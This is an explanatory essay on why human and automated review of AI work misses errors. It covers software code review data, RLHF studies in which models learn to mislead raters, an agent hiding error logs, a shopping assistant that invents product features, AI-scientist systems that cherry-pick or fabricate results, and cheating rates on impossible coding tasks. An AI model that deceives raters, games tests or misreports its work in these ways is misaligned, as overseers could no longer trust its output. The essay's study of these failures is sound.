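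Work that people cannot understand can be dangerous even when the stakes are low. Christiano's argument assumes a perfect measure of how good each decision is, and he chose the low-stakes case because it isolates the problem of finding one. He describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in small steps, and says that things could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand".

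### Code review in software firms

Software firms already face a version of this problem, because AI tools have greatly increased the amount of code people have to check. Developers submit a batch of changes as a "pull request", and colleagues read it, ask for corrections and approve it. Companies record each step, so economists can see what happens to the extra code.

Most of the extra code that developers write with AI tools does not reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741 percent and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by 65 percent, but releases of finished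 software by only 20 percent.

Their explanation is that people still do the later stages, and that more code cannot make up for a shortage of human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when one input is a poor replacement for another. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. For a single stage in which the incoming code and the human work count equally, that would give:

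Y = (½·X^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

X is the code coming in, H is the human work, and Y is the stage's output. All three start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling X raises Y by 21 percent, and however much X grows, Y never rises by more than 26 percent. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the formula shows how a large increase in code can add little to the final product.

The study does not separate review from the other human stages, such as testing and preparing a release. It also does not show directly whether the released software got better or worse, because Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only from ratings and downloads. They found more new apps in the large app marketplaces but no rise in total use, which could mean that many of the new apps were poor or that users had not found them yet.

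Better evidence on review comes from Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, who used records from about 700 firms that subscribe to Jellyfish, an engineering analytics service. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the two economists could compare changes at adopters with changes at firms that had not yet adopted. In the August 2026 version, coding agents raised lines of code by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. The number of completed tasks did not increase by a statistically significant amount, and the data ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision.

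A November version, with records up to August 2026, has larger numbers. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, lines of code rose by 44 percent and completed tasks by 13.7 percent, though the increase in tasks was on the border of statistical significance. The time from submission to approval rose by 56 percent. Changes waited longer for a reviewer, and reviewers then spent longer on them. Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut coding labour by 22.7 percent and raised review labour by 43.4 percent. About four in five firms had adopted AI review tools, as OpenAI has for its own code, but people still did most of the reviewing.

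These results are evidence against the fear that people approve the extra work without checking it. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and the estimate was a slight fall. Woodruff had written that most teams were turning review into a rubber stamp, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. However, Jellyfish's customers may be more careful than the average firm, and the study has no data on outages, as Woodruff points out. The figures also leave out bugs that nobody noticed.

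Telemetry from another vendor, Faros AI, is less reassuring about quality. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) summarises the results, which cover more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests, took 91 percent longer over reviews and had 9 percent more bugs. But if Faros AI counted bugs and pull requests on the same basis, bugs per pull request fell by about 45 percent. That is good news if the firm cares about the quality of an average change, but not if it cares about the total number of faults in its product.

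More reviewers would help, but perhaps slowly. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviewers who already knew the code did 82.8 percent of reviews. New employees need time to learn a firm's code, so even an ordinary problem of volume is partly a problem of comprehension.

Engineers report that they often only partly understand the code they review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and has an interest in making human review look overstretched. Forty-five percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Although 82 percent said developers still reviewed most or all AI-generated code by hand, 58 percent said they understood the intent of a change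 but not every detail. Another 11 percent said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

In the same survey, 68 percent of respondents said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed closer attention, which would make it harder to send reviewers where the danger is. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review, and recommended that experienced engineers check changes to things like payments and access rules. This approach is sensible if people can tell low-risk changes from high-risk ones. Only 22 percent of respondents said their organisations tracked the defects that reached users, which they would need to do to find out whether they had sorted the changes correctly.

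Software firms have two advantages that AI developers may lack. Most ordinary bugs are low-stakes in Christiano's sense, since users complain and the firm fixes them. The firms also let work wait when reviewers could not keep up, though waiting is expensive. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review stays at its present speed, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding. Woodruff worries that managers who see the difference will speed up review by making it less thorough. An AI company racing its competitors would have the same incentive, and more would be at stake.

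### Attention when the work is usually right

The sampling formula treats d, the chance that a reviewer notices a fault, as a fixed number. In practice, d may fall as the work improves. Lermen argues that people who watch a competent automated process stop double-checking after everything turns out to be correct in the first few rounds. Psychologists call this automation complacency.

Lermen's source is a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey of research on people who supervise automated systems, including cockpit automation. They concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both experts and beginners are prone to it, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Reviewers at software firms often work under these conditions, because most of them have their own code to write. Gill similarly says that reviewers skim large changes because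 they cannot read every line and still do the rest of their job.

When reviewers pay less attention, their record becomes hard to interpret. Suppose they find 5 faults per 1,000 outputs one year and 1 per 1,000 the next. If they catch half of the faults in both years, the true rate has fallen from 10 per 1,000 to 2. But if success has made them careless and they catch only a fifth in the second year, the true rate has fallen only to 5. The reviewers' counts are the same in both cases, so the counts alone can't show how much the work has improved.

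Chen and Stratton's results show no sign of such a decline, since reviewers spent more time on each change and commented more. However, their model implies that the AI-written code was of lower quality, and a reviewer who keeps finding mistakes has reason to stay alert. Complacency becomes a greater danger when the agents are nearly always right. By then, most of the remaining faults will be rare ones that a sample is already likely to miss.

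False alarms can have a similar effect. If a company uses an automated monitor to flag suspicious work and most of the flagged work turns out to be harmless, people will start to ignore the warnings. Lermen adds that even a correct warning does not show how to fix the underlying problem.

One precaution is to plant known faults among the outputs and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Planted faults give a direct estimate of d, and seeing them regularly may also help keep reviewers attentive. But the estimate covers only the kinds of fault that someone knew how to plant. If reviewers catch 90 percent of planted coding errors, but nobody thought to plant flawed experimental designs, the company still does not know how often reviewers would notice those.

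## The difference between winning approval and being right

Raters can reject only the errors they notice. This changes which errors remain after a single round of review, and over a whole training run it can also change how many there are.

### What filtering leaves behind

Suppose automated researchers write 1,000 reports. Of these, 100 contain an obvious error, 100 contain a hidden error (one that raters would probably miss), and 800 are correct. Raters reject 90 percent of the reports with obvious errors and 10 percent of those with hidden errors. For simplicity, assume they approve every correct report.

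| | Reports before review | Reports that raters approve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 800 |
| Obvious error | 100 | 10 |
| Hidden error | 100 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 |

Of the 900 approved reports, 100 are still wrong, so the error rate falls from 20 percent to about 11 percent. But 90 percent of the remaining errors are hidden, up from half. Hidden errors affect 10 percent of reports, the same rate as before, because raters rejected a tenth of the reports with hidden errors and a tenth of all reports.

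The approved reports now look much better than they are. A second group of equally able reviewers would have found errors in 100 of the original 1,000 reports, or 10 percent. In the 900 approved reports, they would find 9 obvious errors and 9 hidden ones, or 2 percent. The measured error rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the true rate by less than half. The chance that a reviewer notices the fault in a faulty output, d in the sampling formula, has dropped from 50 percent to 18 percent, although the reviewers are just as careful.

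More rounds of filtering reduce hidden errors slowly. Suppose the company trains its agents to produce correct and flawed reports in the same proportions as the approved ones, has raters filter the new reports, and repeats this. Obvious errors soon disappear. Reports with hidden errors fall to about 4 percent of the total after ten rounds, because raters catch a tenth of them each time. If raters caught none, the share would settle at about 11 percent, or 100 for every 800 correct reports, however many rounds the company ran.

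### When hidden errors multiply

RLHF does more than discard bad reports, because it pushes the model towards whatever scores well. In the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's score and a small β means strong pressure to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this solution to work out when training makes an unwanted trait more common. For hidden errors, their result amounts to:

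new share = h·m₁ / (h·m₁ + (1 − h)·m₀)

For a given prompt, h is the share of outputs that contain a hidden error before training. The average of e^(r/β) is m₁ over outputs with hidden errors and m₀ over all other outputs. Hidden errors become more common if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀. Under weak pressure, this depends on whether outputs with hidden errors have a higher average score than the rest. Under strong pressure, a few outputs with extremely high scores can determine which of m₁ and m₀ is larger, even if most outputs in the same group score badly.

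Hidden errors can multiply without ever scoring higher than correct work, because they still score higher than obvious errors. Suppose a model faces a hard problem. One percent of its answers are correct, 9 percent are wrong but convincing, and 90 percent are obviously wrong. Raters cannot tell the correct answers from the convincing ones, so both get the same score. Once training has eliminated the obviously wrong answers, 10 percent are correct and 90 percent are wrong but convincing. Approval has risen from 10 percent to 100 percent, and correctness from 1 percent to 10 percent.

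Training did not favour the convincing answers over the correct ones here. It kept the ratio at nine to one, which was the ratio in the starting model. When the two kinds of answer score the same, the most that hidden errors can multiply is:

largest possible increase = 1 / (h + c)

where c is the share of correct answers before training. The limit is a factor of ten for the hard problem. For the 1,000 reports, where 80 percent were correct from the start, it is only 1.1. To go beyond the limit, hidden errors have to score higher than correct answers, perhaps because the correct answer comes with awkward caveats.

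People often say that hidden errors multiply when it is easier for a model to learn to look right than to be right. Under the exact solution, "easier to learn" can mean either that the starting model already produces convincing wrong answers much more often than correct ones, or that convincing wrong answers earn more reward. If neither is true, hidden errors can still become more common as obvious ones disappear, but correct answers increase by at least the same factor.

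The exact solution treats each prompt separately, but in real training, what a model learns on one prompt carries over to others. A confident tone may raise the score on every prompt, while knowing the facts about one experiment helps with only a few. This probably makes looking right easier to learn than the formula implies.

Shapira and colleagues tested their condition on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the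 one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the winner sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. To apply it, a company needs a detector that recognises sycophancy during training. Agreement with the user is fairly easy to detect, although they warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. A detector for hidden errors would be much harder to build, because someone would first have to find enough of those errors to train it.

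### The robot hand

A simulated robot that only appeared to grasp a ball is an early example of looking right being easier than being right. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this work with DeepMind's safety team. Raters compared pairs of short video clips, which worked well when the goal was easy to see. For example, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour.

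On the grasping task, raters saw a flat image from one camera, so a hand between the camera and the object looked like a grasp. Putting the hand there is presumably also far easier than closing it around something, so a robot moving at random would have done it much sooner.

More ratings of the same clips would only have reinforced the trick. OpenAI's developers instead drew thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth. The raters couldn't see the error from their one viewpoint. A second viewpoint would have revealed it, but the small amount of extra information from the lines was enough.

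### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of this problem. In its model, an agent acts and a rater sees only part of what happened, such as a log file or a video. The rater forms a belief about the rest and judges the agent's work by its expected value under that belief. J is the average true value of the agent's behaviour, and J_obs is the average value it appears to have. With unlimited ratings, ordinary RLHF trains the agent to maximise J_obs rather than J.

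The rater can be wrong in either direction. E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overestimates the agent's work, counting cases without overestimation as zero. E⁻ is the same for underestimation. It follows that:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

Compare the agent that really is best with the agent that looks best, and suppose that neither is best on both counts. The agent that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the rater overestimates this agent more than the other, underestimates it less, or both.

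Lang and colleagues call the case of greater overestimation "deceptive inflation", though the agent need not intend to deceive anyone. The agent looks better partly because the rater is more mistaken about it. In the other case, "overjustification", the rater has a more accurate picture of the agent's good work, but providing that picture makes the agent do a worse job. They prove that RLHF under these conditions leads to at least one of the two if the same events always produce the same observation.

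Their example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software for running programs on graphics chips. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, and the rater sees only the log. Suppose a failed installation with visible errors is worth −4 to the rater, a failed one with hidden errors is worth −5 because it is harder to repair, and not trying is worth 0. If the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent hid a failure and a 90 percent chance that it never tried, so the result looks worth −0.5 on average. Hiding a failure therefore makes the result one point worse but makes it look 3.5 points better, so training rewards the agent for hiding failures.

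With these numbers, the agent would have no incentive to hide errors if the rater thought that at least 80 percent of silent logs concealed a failure. But suspicion can lead to overjustification. In another example from Lang and colleagues, the agent installs a mathematics library, and a successful installation produces no messages. The agent can turn on detailed logging, but the rater dislikes reading long logs. If the rater doubts that silence means success, the agent learns to produce them anyway. Lang and colleagues compare the agent to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

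An automated researcher might report only the runs that worked, or it might use computing time on extra charts and checks that impress raters but add nothing to the result. If a company penalised it only for leaving out failed runs, it could produce more of these unnecessary charts and checks instead.

The theory covers raters who miss information, mostly because there is too much to read. For example, a rater may have time to read only the final report, though they could in principle open the full record. The theory does not cover raters who see every step of an argument but cannot follow it.

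Lang and colleagues also show that a rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent tends to behave would value its work correctly on average, even without seeing everything. The agent can mislead the rater only when the rater's beliefs about its behavior are out of date. People who discover that silent logs often conceal failures can change their verdicts, but a reward model built from their old verdicts will keep rewarding silent logs until the company collects new ones.

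One possible remedy is to make the reward model account for what the rater cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation examples, using a simulated rater. The corrected method found the best behaviour in three of the four, while ordinary RLHF never found it. However, the method requires knowing what the rater would believe after every possible observation, which is unrealistic for people. Even that knowledge is sometimes not enough, because a successful installation of the graphics software looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding error messages, so no number of comparisons can reveal how much the rater minds the hiding.

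The theorem describes the agent that scores best after unlimited ratings, but real training may never find that agent. *Counterarguing johnswentworth on RL from human feedback*, a forum post defending RLHF, makes this point and argues that whether agents learn to deceive people in practice should depend on empirical facts.

### Wen and colleagues' experiment on human judges

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on how training a model changes people's ability to judge its work. They used the programming problems described earlier and questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens each. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and argued for it.

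The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge the answers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to read the question, passage and model's argument and decide which answer was correct. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The comparison used 250 questions for each task.

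For the reading task, the researchers trained the model separately with two reward models. One learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For programming, they used the simple rule described earlier.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that people approved | Verdicts that were mistaken |
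|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After the AI was trained with the first reward model, people misjudged its reading answers 58.5 percent of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

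The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not being lazy. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the students thought of. On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but people found the trained version's evidence more convincing, and that version was less likely to contradict itself.

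Wen and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that rewarded the model only for being correct. Its answers became correct more often, and they misled people far less often than after ordinary RLHF. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The researchers then tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had been almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write faulty code.

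### The critique and the reply

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found serious problems in its code. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, first posted in December 2025, reports that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story, so they scored an answer and its argument with no way to check either against the text.

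The model in training also received little of each story, because the code cut each one off after about 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent lacked enough information to answer the questions. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

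They then ran a corrected version of the experiment using the reward model based on Chatbot Arena. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 percent to 72 percent. In the original experiment, it had stayed at about 50 percent, which is what guessing would give.

This result fits the condition under which hidden errors multiply. A model that has not seen the relevant part of the story can learn to sound right but can be right only by luck, so the original experiment, intentionally or not, made sounding right easier to learn. Once the model could find the correct answer in the text, training on the same kind of human preferences made it more accurate.

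Chandna and colleagues attribute the misleading behaviour in the simulation entirely to the missing text, but one of their own runs complicates this. They kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning, but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near the level of guessing, but it no longer fell as the reward rose, which was their definition of reward hacking. So the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning had already removed the fall, even with the text missing. Flat accuracy also doesn't rule out the original finding that approval rose while correctness hardly moved. Only new human judgements could show whether the model in this run had also become more convincing.

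They reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, partly because each run took eight expensive processors about three days. For the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited each answer to 384 tokens. They suspect these limits pushed the model towards dense, unreadable programs, but they did not test this.

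The original team replied that the limits on information were part of the design, because real raters do not have time to check long texts either. It added that common training software shortens texts in the same way, but accepted that the largest AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this.

The reply is reasonable about the reward model, up to a point, because raters of automated research often will not have read the underlying records, although they can usually look something up. The reply is much weaker about the model in training. An agent that reports on an experiment normally has access to the results, so training a model without that access is a poor guide to what RLHF would teach such an agent. The paper also presented its methods as standard practice. An appendix lists what the reward model received and omits the story, but few readers would have noticed the omission.

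The human study is still good evidence that a model that cannot learn to be right may learn to be convincing. The people judging the answers had the whole passage, which the reward model did not, yet they approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. This also suggests that three minutes with the source is not enough to protect people from being misled, but it is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The critique weakens the programming result less, because that result does not depend on missing text. However, the programming result rests on ten students, a hand-made reward and a training set with many incomplete problems.

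### An assistant that knew the facts

A later experiment avoids the main flaw because the model had the information it needed and only the rater lacked it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop in which an assistant could see a table of each product's features but the customer could not. The customer, who might want a television with 8K resolution, asked questions, decided whether to buy, and then said which of two conversations had been more satisfying. A large language model played the customer during training.

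As training went on, satisfaction rose and the real value of the advice fell. A purchase that lacked the required feature had a value of −1, buying nothing had a value of 0, and a suitable purchase had a value of up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest available. The average eventually became negative, so customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. In one case, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

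The researchers then tested the trained assistants with 200 people. After talking to the assistant trained in the ordinary way, participants gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the average rating fell to 2.65. The average value of their decisions was −0.16, and the regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64 percent.

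In this experiment, false claims became more common because they received more reward than true ones. Customers are disappointed to hear that no product has the feature they want, but happy if they are falsely told that one does. The facts were in the table, so the assistant could have learned to tell the truth just as easily.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, compared the assistant's claims before and after the same training. When the table showed that a product lacked the desired feature, the share of responses claiming that the product had it rose from 11.8 percent before training to 67.9 percent after. When the table left the feature blank, the share rose from 20.9 percent to 84.5 percent. The study also gave the model multiple-choice questions about the products and used the probabilities it assigned to each answer as a measure of its beliefs. These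 beliefs changed much less than the claims, which suggests that training mainly weakened the connection between what the model believed and what it told customers.

These experiments used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the training feedback came from a simulated customer who could not check a claim before rating it. They show that the effect does not depend on shortened texts, but not how large it would be at a company that trains much stronger models with tests and rubrics as well as human ratings. Even the critics, Chandna and colleagues, write that optimising for human feedback clearly creates incentives to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they doubt that much can be learned from the original experiment about training on paid raters' verdicts.

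The shop experiment also tested a remedy in which customers learned how their purchase turned out before rating the assistant. During training, a language model simulated the result of each purchase, and the simulated customer then rated the conversation. Human participants rated the assistant trained this way 3.69 before they knew the outcome and 3.71 after. The average value of their decisions rose to 0.43, and the regret rate fell to 23 percent.

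A company could do the same with research by asking for a verdict only after someone has repeated the experiment or tried to use the result. For a routine experiment, this might take a few hours of computing time. For a claim about how an AI system will behave over years of use, the outcome would come too late to train on. A simulated outcome would be only as good as the model that produced it.

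## Errors that reviewers miss in a single piece of research

How to help reviewers catch an error depends on why they miss it. A reviewer who never saw the failed runs needs records of them, but more records will not help a reviewer who cannot follow the argument. The table sorts errors by why reviewers miss them.

| Why the reviewer misses the error | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
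| The report leaves out the evidence | Agents try twenty methods and report only the best | The full record of runs |
| The fault is in a file that nobody opens | A script puts near-copies of the test questions into the training data | Reading the script, or testing on new data |
| The work passes the tests provided but fails elsewhere | A program stores the expected answers and returns them | Tests that the agent has not seen |
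| People rarely make this kind of mistake | An agent gives a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose | A reviewer who knows how AI systems go wrong |
| The argument is beyond the reader | A safety argument depends on concepts nobody has learned | Learning the concepts, if anyone can teach them |

Some errors belong in more than one row, and all of them can happen by accident. An AI system could also hide errors on purpose, and those would probably be even harder to find.

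### Evidence missing from the report

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. A user describes a machine-learning research task, and each system plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes a paper.

The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it online. The systems had to develop software that learns a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. One rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Because the researchers controlled all the data, they could test separately for each of four pitfalls.

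To see whether the systems favoured easy benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), the researchers had them choose four out of 20. The names did not indicate difficulty, but each benchmark was listed with the best previous score, which was higher for the easier ones. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0 percent when the researchers removed the scores. Agent Laboratory did not choose by difficulty. In 82.4 percent of 945 runs, it picked the first four benchmarks on the list, which was in random order.

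Data leakage means that test data gets into training, so a high score may show memory rather than skill. In a test of the AI Scientist v2, researchers gave 20 or 30 percent of the test examples the wrong label, so an honest method could score only about 80 or 70 percent. The system reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs and 97.5 percent in another. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it made up, rather than training on the test data, and the finished papers did not always mention this.

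To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers gave the systems two equally valid metrics and altered the test data so that results would look worse on one of them. Neither system consistently chose the more flattering metric. But Agent Laboratory reported only one particular metric in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither metric in 16 of its 40 runs and used others it chose itself.

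The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both did badly on selective reporting. Each system runs several experiments and then uses an automatic scoring step to pick one to take forward. The researchers gave this step five experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best results in development had the worst test score. The choice should have stayed the same, because test data is only for a final check. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst development results 49 percent of the time, up from 0 percent, and Agent Laboratory did so 10 percent of the time, up from 1 percent.

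Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported result, even if every number is real. Suppose an agent tries 20 methods on 500 test questions, and each method would get 70 percent right in the long run. Luck alone will spread their scores by a few points. If the scores vary independently, the best score will be about 74 percent, and a paper that describes only that method will report an improvement that does not exist. *ProbeAudit* (2026) makes the same point about how AI systems choose experiments, arguing that a record of only the winner cannot show whether the choice rested on evidence or luck.

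Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer, Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four pitfalls. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the code and the logs, which record every step of the work.

| Pitfall | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
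| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Half of the 200 projects in each set had the pitfall, so a detector that flipped a coin or always answered "yes" would be right about 50 percent of the time. A coin-flipping detector would usually score between 43 and 57 percent on a set this size, so only the result for benchmark choice was even slightly better than chance.

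A better detector might do better with the logs, but it could not recover facts that the paper leaves out. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that an AI reviewer that reads only the paper could not tell if all of the paper's ablation studies (experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributes) were made up. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of an AI Scientist system by Beel and colleagues, who found incorrect or invented results in four of the system's seven papers.

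Logs and code did help the detector, but they may help less in practice. The detector worked from written rules for the specific pitfall it was looking for, which a reviewer facing an unknown fault would not have. The researchers also planted the leakage and the misused metrics by hand, because the two systems rarely or never produced clear cases themselves.

The detector also raises false alarms. When given the logs and code, it flagged 78 percent of the faulty projects but also 30 percent of the sound ones. If 50 projects in 1,000 had a given pitfall, it would flag 39 of them along with 285 sound projects. Someone would have to go through all 324 warnings, and only 12 percent would be correct.

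*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), a later version of the study, added undisclosed changes to the dataset as a fifth pitfall. Overall accuracy was 53.7 percent from the paper alone and 81.5 percent with the logs and code. Both research systems date from early 2025 and ran on models that are now old, so the rates of misbehaviour may not apply to current agents. Having the logs should still help with newer agents, because even a better agent's paper leaves out most of what the agent did.

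### Faults in files that nobody opens

A reviewer can have every file and still miss a fault, because nobody reads them all. Data leakage is a good example. Suppose a company wants a program to detect dishonest answers from an AI model. It gives an agent 2,000 answers that people have labelled honest or dishonest. To get more data, the agent writes four paraphrases of each answer, for a total of 10,000 answers. It shuffles them, trains the detector on 8,000 and tests it on the remaining 2,000. The detector classifies 95 percent of the test answers correctly.

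The agent did two steps in the wrong order. It paraphrased the answers before dividing them, so different versions of the same answer ended up on both sides. Each test answer has four relatives, and each relative has about a 1 in 5 chance of being in the test set too. The chance that at least one relative is in the training set is therefore:

1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.998

Only about three of the 2,000 test answers have no relative there. For the rest, the detector can recognise a familiar answer and recall its label without learning anything about dishonesty. The score it gets is:

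reported score = s·m + (1 − s)·a

Here s is the share of test answers that have a related answer in the training set, m is the detector's accuracy on those test answers, and a is its accuracy on answers that are new to it. If s is 100 percent, m is 95 percent and a is 70 percent, the reported score is 95 percent. The company will see the 70 percent accuracy only when it uses the detector on new answers.

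Every sentence in the agent's report could be true. The agent trained the detector on 8,000 answers and tested it on 2,000 others, and the detector got 95 percent right. The log would show no errors, and a search for identical texts in the two sets would find nothing, because the paraphrases differ in wording. To see the fault, a reviewer would have to open the data preparation script and notice that it paraphrases the answers before splitting them, so versions of the same answer can end up in both sets. If the agent had numbered the original answers, the reviewer could also check whether the same numbers appear in both sets.

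The reviewer could catch this error without opening any file by collecting 200 new answers, having people label them and running the detector on them. A score near 70 percent would show that something was wrong, though not what. This takes more work than reading a script, but it would also expose faults that the reviewer had not thought to look for.

Human researchers also make leakage errors. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites a survey by Kapoor and Narayanan of 294 papers in 17 fields. When they corrected for eight common types of leakage, complex machine-learning models no longer appeared to outperform older methods.

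The programs that run tests get even less attention, because many researchers use them and assume that someone else has checked them. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a fault in a program that loaded questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of how truthfully models answer. The program always listed the correct answers first, so a model with a slight preference for early options would score too high. One model got a perfect score. Readers can't tell from a published score whether an audit found nothing wrong or never examined the faulty part.

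The wording of a task can also give away its answer. *Self-Reflective APIs* (2026) tests how well AI agents recover from errors when given different kinds of error message. In an early version of the experiment, ordinary detailed messages seemed to work about as well as the paper's new kind. The researchers traced this to text that contained the answers, and without that check they would have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), agents had to find the part of a program that needed changing, and 63 of 199 task descriptions named the right file. The rate was almost as high in a comparison group from outside the benchmark, so the leak probably came from the way people ordinarily describe bugs.

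### Work that passes its tests and fails elsewhere

Tests can be free of leaks and still measure the wrong thing. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes models that got top scores on questions about chest X-rays without seeing any images. The wording of the questions probably contained clues. A reviewer who reran the test would get the same scores. To find out that the models could not read X-rays, the reviewer would have to try something the test did not include, such as swapping the images.

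An agent may also write a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. If a test checks a function on three inputs, the agent can store the three expected answers and return them. AI companies measure this tendency with impossible coding tasks, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Bowkis and colleagues cite the system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, for two models from spring 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29 percent of the time.

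*Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for two other models. Anthropic also tested these models on impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and repeated both tests with an instruction not to cheat.

| Model | Coding problems | Coding problems, told not to cheat | Computer tasks | Computer tasks, told not to cheat |
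|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less, and the instruction worked much better on it. Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks when given the instruction. Anthropic has released several models since, so these rates may be out of date.

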